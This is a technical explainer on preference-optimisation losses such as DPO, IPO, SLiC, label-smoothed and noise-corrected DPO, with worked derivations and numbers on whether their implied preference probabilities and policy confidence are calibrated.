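# Do smoothed preference losses give calibrated reward and policy confidence?

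## What are a preference loss, an implied reward and a calibrated probability?

After a large language model learns to predict text, its developers adjust it using judgements about its output, usually comparisons. A person, or an AI model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark form a preference pair. A preference loss assigns each pair a number, which is small when the model being trained rates the marked response well above the other and large when the model rates the marked response lower. Training reduces the average of this number over many thousands of pairs.

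A preference label records only which response the annotator chose, so it is the same whether the annotator could hardly decide or found the other response absurd. Ordinary losses push the model towards certainty in both cases. Label smoothing makes the label less certain to try to avoid this. It is hard to settle whether the resulting confidence can be trusted, partly because "confidence" can mean two quantities. Reward confidence is the probability, calculated from the model, that people prefer one response to another. Policy confidence is the probability that the language model produces a given answer.

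### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A is that the sky reflects the sea. Response B is that air scatters blue light more than red. An annotator in a hurry marks A as the better response.

The standard statistical description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of a vote for A depends on the two rewards alone:

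P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is called the margin, written m. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the margin, so the probability stays the same. The model also assumes that people's preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B with probability 0.88 and B beats C with probability 0.88, each margin is 2, so the margin between A and C is 4 and A must beat C with probability 0.98. Real annotators may not behave this way.

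To learn rewards from data, developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They fit the model by minimising −log σ(m), where the margin m is now the reward of the marked response minus the reward of the other. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. With many votes on the same pair, the loss is lowest when σ(m) matches the true split of the votes (which makes it a "proper" loss), but with one mark per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.

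### DPO in three steps

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model of this kind then scores the language model's output while a second round of training raises the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, spread quickly. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that many groups were struggling to reproduce the older pipeline in the open when the paper came out in May 2023, but that people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

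The derivation starts from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. Call the language model a policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, normally the language model before preference training. This is the default in the TRL library if the user doesn't supply a reference model, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference.

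The second step finds the best policy in closed form. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the log of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). That denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). What remains is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The divergence is smallest when the two coincide, so the best policy is

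π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, note that as β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, and as β grows without limit, the policy stays at the reference. A reward advantage of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent preference. That advantage multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 at β = 1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, where a moderate preference among people becomes a near-certain choice by the policy.

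The last step runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. Put the trainable model π in the place of π*, substitute into the reward-model loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

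loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the marked winner and y_l the loser. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implied reward. It fixes the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which does no harm in comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses nothing: provided the reference model gives every response some probability, each Bradley-Terry reward function has an equivalent of this form for some policy. The difference between two implied rewards is the margin m again, with β included, and σ(m) is the implied preference probability. Reward confidence in a DPO-trained model means this number.

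Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, each the sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Some invented figures for the two answers about the sky:

| Response | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (marked winner) | −18 | −20 | +2 |
| B (loser) | −24 | −21 | −3 |

The log-ratios differ by 5. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 0.5, the implied preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the same log-ratios give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. Reward confidence therefore can't be interpreted without knowing β.

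The policy probability of A is different from the implied preference probability. It is e^(−18), or about one in 66 million, because there are so many ways to phrase an answer. It can also change while the implied preference probability stays the same. If the trained model's log-probabilities were −23 and −29, both responses would be less likely than under the reference model, but the margin and the loss would not change. This happens in practice. Hugging Face's documentation describes DPO as typically working by suppressing the losing response rather than by raising the winning one. At the start of training, the model and its reference are the same, so every margin is zero and every implied preference probability is 0.5, however strongly the model already favours one of the answers.

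### Label smoothing and its two conventions

The ordinary loss treats the marked pair as a target of (1, 0): all the weight on the winner, none on the loser. Label smoothing replaces that with (1 − s, s), and the loss becomes

−(1 − s) log σ(m) − s log σ(−m)

This simplifies to the ordinary loss plus s · m, so smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the margin. In the example above, with β = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.52. On a single pair, the smoothed loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, where σ(m) = 1 − s, while the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

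Chowdhury and colleagues trace this version of DPO to Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, who proposed it in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO. They use ε both for the smoothing rate, which gives the weights 1 − ε and ε, and for the flip rate, the share of labels in the data that point the wrong way. The trainer chooses the smoothing rate s, whereas the flip rate is a property of the data and is usually unknown. Their theory assumes that the learner knows ε, and they say that in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

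Label smoothing is older than preference training. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Much as in preference training, a target of exactly 1 for the right class meant the network could always lower its loss by pushing that class's score further above the rest. Label smoothing keeps the true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaces it with a class drawn at random. With ε = 0.1, this cut the error by about 0.2 percentage points. The paper presents the method as a way to make the network less confident and more adaptable, and it reports accuracy but does not test whether the softened probabilities match any real frequency.

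The random draw can land on the true class again, so the true class gets weight 1 − ε + ε/K and each other class gets ε/K, where K is the number of classes. Recent work such as *MaxSup* (2025) keeps this convention and writes the rate as α. With two classes, α = 0.1 gives the target (0.95, 0.05), so α equals 2s. Preference-training code generally puts the full rate on the loser instead. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, a smoothing value of 0.1 puts weight 0.9 on the winner and 0.1 on the loser. Using a rate from an image paper in such code without halving it therefore smooths twice as much as intended.

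The setting's name is also ambiguous. In the older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the argument `label_smoothing` switched on conservative DPO. On the current page, one of its uses is in "Robust DPO", the noise-corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, where it is the assumed probability that a label is flipped. Robust DPO subtracts the term for the reversed pair, while conservative DPO adds it, so two experiments that both report "label smoothing 0.1" may have pushed the margins in opposite directions.

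### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

A probability is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, the event should occur with frequency p among all cases where the model's confidence is p.

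No finite test set contains enough predictions of exactly 0.8137 to check this, so in practice people group predictions with similar confidence into bins. The table groups 100 invented preference pairs this way. Confidence here means the higher of the two responses' implied preference probabilities, so it is never below 0.5.

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Mean confidence | Share where the favoured response won | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
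|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed shares against the mean confidences. If a model is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Here the points on the right fall below it because the model is overconfident there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, 0.07. It adds up absolute gaps, so the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin increases the error rather than offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere.

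ECE is noisy when bins are small. The bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds ten pairs, and a perfectly calibrated model's favourites could easily win only seven of them by bad luck. A useless model can also have a low ECE. The favoured response won in 68 of the 100 pairs, so a model that picked the same favourites with a confidence of 0.68 every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not show which calls were close. Such a model lacks resolution, the ability to separate cases whose true frequencies differ.

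Preference datasets store the winner first, so if pairs were binned by the implied probability of the first response, that response would win every time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore enters each pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed to match. The diagram then covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and is symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. Folding the data around the favoured response, as in the table above, gives the same ECE provided the bins are symmetric too.

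### Calibrated to what?

This does not settle which event to count. Guo and colleagues count how often the predicted class is the right one, and their datasets have one right class for each input. For a preference pair, there are at least four events one could count. Suppose that 70 per cent of the annotators in a project actually prefer the answer about the sea, that annotators click the wrong button one time in ten, and that the general public has been taught science better than the annotators.

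| Event | What one would count | Value for response A |
|---|---|---|
| The next annotator's vote | Fresh labels from the same project | 0.66 |
| The error-free preference | The same annotators' choices without slips | 0.70 |
| The population's preference | Choices by a random sample of users | 0.45, say |
| Factual correctness | Whether the answer is true | 0 |

A's share of the vote is 0.66 because 63 of the 70 users who favour A click correctly and 3 of the 30 who favour B click A by mistake. A model whose implied preference probability is 0.66 is calibrated to the votes but slightly underconfident about the error-free preference, which is 0.70. That probability would be misleading as evidence about a fact, such as the colour of the sky.

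Held-out labels, the usual test data, measure only the first of these. The others need further assumptions or data. The hardest distinction to make is between a slip and a genuine disagreement, because they look the same when each pair has only one vote. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise and cites studies that put this noise at 20 to 40 per cent. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct, which assumes that a correct label exists. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model mislabelling and uncertainty as separate sources of noise, which seems safer. The choice has large effects. Someone who treated the whole 34 per cent minority in the example as mistakes, and corrected for a flip rate of 0.34, would conclude that the error-free preference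 for A is 1. That estimate would leave out the 30 per cent of annotators who genuinely disagree.

Factual correctness is a different kind of event. Comparing two answers cannot establish it, because both may be false or both true. It is the natural event for policy confidence, where we ask whether the answers a model gives with probability 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues write in their introduction that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A policy that reproduced the spread of human opinion would assert it that often.

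*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibrated" in yet another sense. An implied reward is calibrated if, for each response separately, log(π/π_ref) equals the true reward divided by β. Xiao and colleagues are concerned that DPO can widen the margin while making the winner less likely, as described earlier. They add two squared penalties to the DPO loss, which pull the winner's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the loser's towards −1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the targets are +5 and −5, which give a margin of 1 and an implied preference probability of 0.73 for every labelled pair, however close the annotator's decision was. (The formula in the paper leaves β out of the sigmoid, which gives 0.99995 instead.) Neither probability comes from counting votes, and Xiao and colleagues distinguish their usage from the calibration of confidence scores. Calibration in their sense therefore does not establish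 that reward confidence is calibrated in the sense used here.

In statistical learning theory, a loss is "classification-calibrated" if minimising it gives the margin the right sign, so that the model ranks the majority's choice first. The hinge loss, which PyTorch's library offers alongside DPO, has this property. It penalises only margins below a fixed threshold. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the same margin whether 60 or 95 per cent of annotators prefer A.

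## Which preference losses reward honest probabilities?

A model can learn how large a majority is only if its loss is lowest, on average, when it predicts the true share of the votes. Statisticians and weather forecasters worked out which losses have this property. Their results also apply to preference training, but a preference loss acts on a margin, which must first be converted into a probability.

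### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. In their convention higher scores are better, whereas for a training loss lower is better.

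The zero-one score, which depends only on whether the favoured outcome occurred, is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99 gives the same expected score. A linear score, which equals the probability given to the actual outcome, is not proper. With the same true probability, reporting 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.7.

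The log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Suppose a share p of voters prefer response A and the model states q. The log loss is −log q if A wins and −log(1 − q) if B wins, so its expected value is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. The Brier score is the squared error, (1 − q)² if A wins and q² if B wins. Its expected value, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², has the derivative 2(q − p), which again is zero only at q = p. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score.)

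The Brier score and log loss can rank errors in a stated probability differently. If the true probability p is 0.8, stating 0.6 adds 0.040 to the expected Brier score and stating 0.99 adds 0.036. The same statements add 0.09 and 0.43 to the expected log loss, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty far more heavily.

### Calibration and resolution in one number

Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer the first response in half of the pairs, and 60 per cent prefer it in the other half. Overall, the first response wins 75 per cent of the votes. The table compares three models.

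| Model | Stated for the 0.9 pairs | Stated for the 0.6 pairs | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| True values | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.0241 | 0.0225 | 0.1891 |

The last column follows from the two before it:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

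Uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which no model can change because it depends only on the overall share of wins. Resolution is the average squared distance between that overall share and the true frequency in each group of pairs given the same probability. Both groups' frequencies here are 0.15 from 0.75, so resolution is 0.0225. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the true frequency among the pairs given that probability. Even the true probabilities score 0.165, because individual votes still vary.

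The constant model and the true values both have an ECE of zero, so only the Brier score distinguishes them. Weather forecasters have a similar baseline, the long-run record for the date and place. Gneiting and Raftery describe this baseline as calibrated by construction but often not sharp, and they argue that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

The overconfident model scores slightly worse than the constant one, but it is more useful because replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.80 with 0.6 would fully correct its probabilities. No such replacement would fix the constant model, which gives every pair the same probability.

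### From a margin to a probability

A margin can be any number from minus to plus infinity. The function that connects it with a probability is called a link, and the loss determines which link is right. Write φ(m) for the loss when the marked winner leads by m. If a share p of voters choose A, the expected loss at a margin of m in A's favour is pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m). Setting the derivative to zero and solving for p gives

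p = φ′(−m) / (φ′(m) + φ′(−m))

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that, for a differentiable loss without flat stretches, this formula is the only consistent way to read the margin as a probability. For DPO, φ(m) = −log σ(m), so the formula reduces to p = σ(m). The best margin for an 80 per cent majority is therefore log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The same sigmoid can give misleading probabilities with another loss. The exponential loss e^(−m), which is standard in classification, has the readout σ(2m). Its best margin for an 80 per cent majority is 0.69, which an ordinary sigmoid turns into 0.67, so the model would look underconfident even though it had learned the right margin.

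### IPO's linear link

The same problem arises with a well-known alternative to DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the logistic loss with a squared one, mainly to prevent overfitting. Their method, IPO, works on the difference between the two log-ratios before any multiplication by β. Call this difference h. The loss is

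(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the part of β. With τ = 0.1, every label pulls h towards 5 in favour of the marked winner. If 80 per cent of voters choose A, the pulls are towards +5 in 80 per cent of cases and towards −5 in the rest, and a squared loss settles at the average, which is 3. In general the optimum is h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), so the correct readout is p = 0.5 + τh. Here that is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same target for training on a single label that already carries the share p.

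Treating τh as a DPO margin gives σ(0.3) = 0.57 instead. Even when the vote is unanimous and h is 5, the sigmoid gives only 0.62. Changing τ makes no difference, because τh is always 0.5 for a unanimous vote. Comparing the two methods by applying a sigmoid to both would therefore make IPO look badly underconfident, because the sigmoid is the wrong way to convert IPO's margin to a probability.

Mey and Loog (2019) point out in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* that, under the squared loss, only a bounded range of scores can be read as probabilities. If a trained model produces a score difference of h = 7, the linear readout returns a probability of 1.2. Clipping brings this down to 1, but every difference above 5 then gets the same probability.

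The result of 0.8 also assumes that each pair can take its own value of h. In a real policy, h for A against C must equal h for A against B plus h for B against C. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8. On a linear scale, A would have to beat C with probability 1.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true probability is 0.94. Azar and colleagues show that the optimal h depends on how each response does on average against all the sampled responses. If A, B and C are equally common, the linear readout gives 0.75 for A against B and 0.99 for A against C. IPO therefore gives the wrong probabilities even when the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whereas DPO could represent all the correct ones.

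### Why a hinge loss has no readout

SLiC, another alternative to DPO, uses a hinge loss. Xiao and colleagues write it as max{0, 1 − βh}, or max{0, 1 − m}, where m is the margin. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which the hinge compares the two log-probabilities without a reference model and a second term rewards giving the winner a high probability.

Between margins of −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

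p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 + m) = 1 − (2p − 1)m

This is a straight line, which slopes down until m reaches 1 if A has any majority. Beyond that, votes for A add no loss and votes for B add more and more, so the expected loss rises. The minimum is at m = 1 whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. Mey and Loog state the general condition that a loss can identify probabilities only if different probabilities have different best scores. SLiC's second term does not restore the lost information, because it keeps raising the winner's probability after a pair has cleared the threshold, however close the vote was.

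*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family of convex losses. The table shows how differently these losses represent a majority preference when β and τ are both 0.1 and each pair can take its own value.

| Loss | Best h at p = 0.6 | Best h at p = 0.8 | Best h at p = 0.95 | Correct readout | σ(0.1h) at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
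| DPO (logistic) | 4.1 | 13.9 | 29.4 | σ(0.1h) | 0.80 |
| IPO (squared) | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 0.1h | 0.57 |
| Hinge, as in SLiC | 10 | 10 | 10 | none | 0.73 |

The losses' effects on the policy differ just as much. With an 80 per cent majority for A, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million relative to the reference model, while IPO's multiplies them by 20.

Smoothing the corner of the hinge makes the loss strictly proper but hardly helps in practice. *Composite Binary Losses* studies the family log(1 + e^(α(1−m)))/α, which approaches the hinge as α grows. At α = 10, probabilities from 0.502 to 0.993 correspond to margins between 0.5 and 1.5. At α = 100, the same probabilities correspond to margins between 0.95 and 1.05, so small training errors in the margin would cause large errors in the probability.

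### What recent theory adds

The sigmoid is also the right readout for some losses other than DPO. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, construct a family of such losses called Bregman preference optimization. They define the ratio R = e^(−m), the model's odds that the loser is the better response, and match it to the true odds. Any strictly convex function can measure the mismatch. One choice gives DPO, and another gives the loss R² − 2/R. They prove that, with enough model capacity, all of these losses have the same optimal policy as DPO.

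The losses differ in how strongly each preference pair influences the model during training. This affects the result when model capacity is limited or optimisation is imperfect, which Kim and colleagues say is often the case. Their experiments show higher win rates and more diverse responses than DPO, including a 55.9 per cent length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These results measure the generated text, so they don't show whether any member of the family gives better calibrated margins.

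*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It breaks DPO into three parts: the penalty for leaving the reference model, a model of how people choose, and the training loss. Proper losses supply the penalty and the training loss. The main theorem is that any strictly increasing loss function, convex or not, can go with any strictly increasing choice function, because some strictly proper loss always connects them. The framework also covers annotators who decline to choose, which the Bradley-Terry model does not allow. It excludes IPO's squared loss because that loss rises again once the winner leads by more than the target, though Zhou and colleagues list a clipped version with a linear link.

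Designers have this freedom when choosing a method, but not when reading probabilities from the trained model. With ordinary preference data, the loss scores a vote for B with the same function as a vote for A, but reverses the sign of the margin. The link formula then determines which margin minimises the expected loss, whatever choice model the designer had in mind. For the logistic loss, an 80 per cent majority always leads to a margin of 1.39.

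For example, some DPO variants such as SimPO subtract a fixed lead γ from the margin m, which makes the loss −log σ(m − γ). Zhou and colleagues show that their framework covers this loss. But with γ = 1 and an 80 per cent majority, the expected loss is lowest at m = 2.15. There, σ(m) is 0.90 and σ(m − γ) is 0.76, so neither gives the correct probability of 0.80.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the logistic loss and study other sources of error. A step in one of their proofs bounds the error in the implied preference probabilities when training stops short of the true log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the average loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, these probabilities are within 0.05 of the true ones on average, so the logistic loss itself is sound.

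The restriction arises because DPO uses differences between rewards. For any three responses A, B and C, the margins for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Wills and colleagues compute the same sum for the true log-odds, square it and average it over random triples. This average, which they call the "triangle-curl", is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

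DPO can match the true preference probabilities only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, and a consistent ranking does not guarantee this. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.8. The ranking is consistent, but the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39. If the three pairs are equally common, DPO's best fit gives probabilities of 0.73 for the first two and 0.87 for the third. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, it is underconfident about two pairs and overconfident about the other.

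Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by a sum of terms. One shrinks as the network grows, others reflect the limited number of labels, and the triangle-curl term remains however large the network is. They also prove that a nonzero curl causes some excess loss, as long as the true and stated probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

### When does minimising a proper loss give calibration?

A model can be calibrated without finding the true probabilities, as the constant forecast of 0.75 showed. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) study when training on a proper loss achieves this weaker goal in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* It doesn't always do so, though many practitioners assume it does. In a simple counterexample from the paper, one class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, the true probability of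 either class is 0.5 throughout. Logistic regression fits a curve that rises steadily through this region, so it is miscalibrated there. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

Their answer is a test that one can apply to the finished model. Take its predictions and pass them through a simple function that changes gradually, without looking at the inputs again. If no such function lowers the loss much, the model is close to calibrated, and the converse also holds. For the log loss, the function acts on the margin. If the best function would lower the average loss by only 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01. (They use a smooth measure of calibration error that avoids the jumps caused by ECE's bins.)

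Błasiok and colleagues argue that deep networks plausibly pass this test, because a few extra layers could represent any such function and training would already have achieved the gain. They describe this as a heuristic for networks in general, but their formal guarantee requires a class of models that can incorporate the extra function with little added complexity.

Preference models do not fully meet that requirement. Multiplying every margin by a constant keeps the margins consistent across three responses, but applying a nonlinear function generally does not. In the example with three preferences of 0.8, a simple function could map both 0.73 and 0.87 to 0.8, which would make the probabilities exactly right and lower the average log loss from 0.518 to 0.500. No set of rewards can produce the margins this requires, so a larger network would not achieve the improvement, but a separate correction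 applied after training could.

Even multiplying all margins by a constant may be hard for DPO. A reward model can double its margins by doubling the weights of its last layer. A DPO policy would have to double the log-ratio of every complete response while keeping its next-token probabilities summing to one at each step. Scaling the output logits doesn't achieve this, because it also changes the part of the distribution inherited from the reference model. Experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training finds the right adjustment.

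The test also concerns the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers were miscalibrated because they fitted small training sets exactly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low test loss. They consider the gap between training and test loss negligible when a language model sees each part of a huge corpus only once. Preference datasets are far smaller. If a model trains on one several times or memorises individual votes, rescaling its predictions can still greatly reduce the loss on new pairs.

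Calibration on fresh pairs from the same source is still weak evidence of calibration on other pairs. Preference training changes which responses the model writes, and the new responses may differ from those the annotators compared. The guarantee also applies only to the votes as recorded, including annotators' mistakes, and label smoothing or noise correction changes which probabilities minimize the loss.

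## What probability does each treatment of label noise aim for?

Suppose that 90 per cent of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that every annotator clicks the wrong button one time in ten. The error-free preference p is then 0.9 and the flip rate ε is 0.1. As before, correct clicks and slips together give A a share of the recorded votes equal to

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

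which is 0.82 here. A model trained on these votes could end up at 0.82, at 0.9 or somewhere else, depending on how its loss treats the errors. To find out where, assume at first that every pair has unlimited votes and that the model can give each pair its own margin.

The algebra is easier in terms of the majority's lead, 2p − 1, which is A's share minus B's. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes DPO's probabilities on this scale, where reversing a label only changes the sign. Label errors multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, which here cuts it from 0.8 to 0.64, or shares of 0.82 and 0.18.

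### Four losses and their optima

The log loss is lowest when σ(m) equals A's share of the total weight, so adding up the weights is enough to find the target probability for each of the first three losses below.

Plain DPO gives each vote's full weight to the marked winner. A's share of the weight is q, so σ(m) settles at 0.82. This probability matches the recorded votes but is underconfident about the error-free preference.

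Smoothed DPO gives 1 − s to the marked winner and s to the other response. A's share is now

(1 − s)q + s(1 − q) = s + (1 − 2s)q

This is the same formula as for clicking errors, with s in place of ε and q in place of p. Smoothing therefore has the same effect on the optimum as adding a second round of clicking errors to the recorded labels. With s = 0.1, the lead shrinks from 0.64 to 0.512 and the optimal σ(m) is 0.756, which is underconfident even about the recorded votes.

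Noise-corrected DPO gives the marked winner a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is more than 1, and the other response a negative weight of −ε/(1 − 2ε). A's share is

((1 − ε)q − ε(1 − q)) / (1 − 2ε) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = p

so σ(m) settles at 0.9.

The fourth treatment leaves the labels alone and puts the noise into the model's prediction. Its loss for a marked winner with margin m is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

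The bracketed expression is the probability of the recorded vote if σ(m) is the error-free preference. The average loss is lowest when that probability equals q, which happens when σ(m) = p.

| Loss | Optimal σ(m) | Value | Lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | q | 0.820 | 0.640 | 1.52 |
| Smoothed DPO, s = 0.1 | s + (1 − 2s)q | 0.756 | 0.512 | 1.13 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.900 | 0.800 | 2.20 |
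| Noise in the prediction | (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.900 | 0.800 | 2.20 |

All four losses rank A first, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Their probabilities differ most when a large majority prefers the same response. If everyone prefers A, plain DPO gives A a probability of 0.9 and smoothed DPO gives it 0.82, which is the highest the smoothed model can reach for any pair.

Errors also cause problems when margins must be consistent across pairs. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with an error-free probability of 0.9, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so A beats C with probability 0.988. After clicking errors, the three frequencies are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89. The third log-odds should equal the sum of the first two, which is 3.03, but it is only 2.09, so no set of rewards fits all three frequencies. If the pairs are equally common, plain DPO's best fit is 0.78, 0.78 and 0.93. These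 probabilities don't match even the recorded votes, whereas both corrections aim for probabilities that rewards can represent.

### Mitchell's case for smoothing

According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Mitchell's *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO* (2023) makes the same assumption that labels are flipped at random. If one of two responses is truly better, one label in ten is wrong, and we know nothing else about the pair, then a label favoring A means A is better with probability 0.9. A target of 1 is therefore too high, and smoothing with s = 0.1 lowers it to 0.9.

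But this reasoning adjusts the target for errors that the data may already include. If one of ten annotators mistakenly picks the worse response, plain DPO learns a probability of 0.9, and smoothing at a rate of 0.1 then lowers it to 0.82. The same happens when the model learns from many similar pairs with one vote each, as long as it averages over them instead of memorising each label.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes conservative DPO as a way to train on soft labels and finds that it fits the data distribution accurately. If 82 per cent of a pair's voters chose A, training with weights of 0.82 and 0.18 leads to σ(m) = 0.82. Smoothing with the same formula causes a bias when the trainer applies one constant rate to votes that already show how divided the annotators are.

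Chowdhury and colleagues reach the smoothed loss by another route, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats for a variant of DPO. They begin with the loss that has the noise in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

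The right-hand side is the smoothed loss, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on a loss with the correct optimum, but its own optimum is elsewhere. The two sides are equal only at a margin of zero, and the gap between them widens with the margin. At a margin of 2.20 in favour of the marked response, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.33. Minimising the bound therefore favours margins that are too small.

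### Removing the bias from the loss

To construct their loss, Chowdhury and colleagues look for an expression whose log-odds stay equal to m in spite of the noise. They use

σ(m)^(1−ε) / σ(−m)^ε

Dividing this by the same expression for the reversed pair gives σ(m)/σ(−m), whose logarithm is m. The two expressions are not probabilities, because at m = 1 and ε = 0.1 they are 0.86 and 0.32, which add up to more than 1. The noise-corrected loss is the negative logarithm of the first expression, divided by 1 − 2ε.

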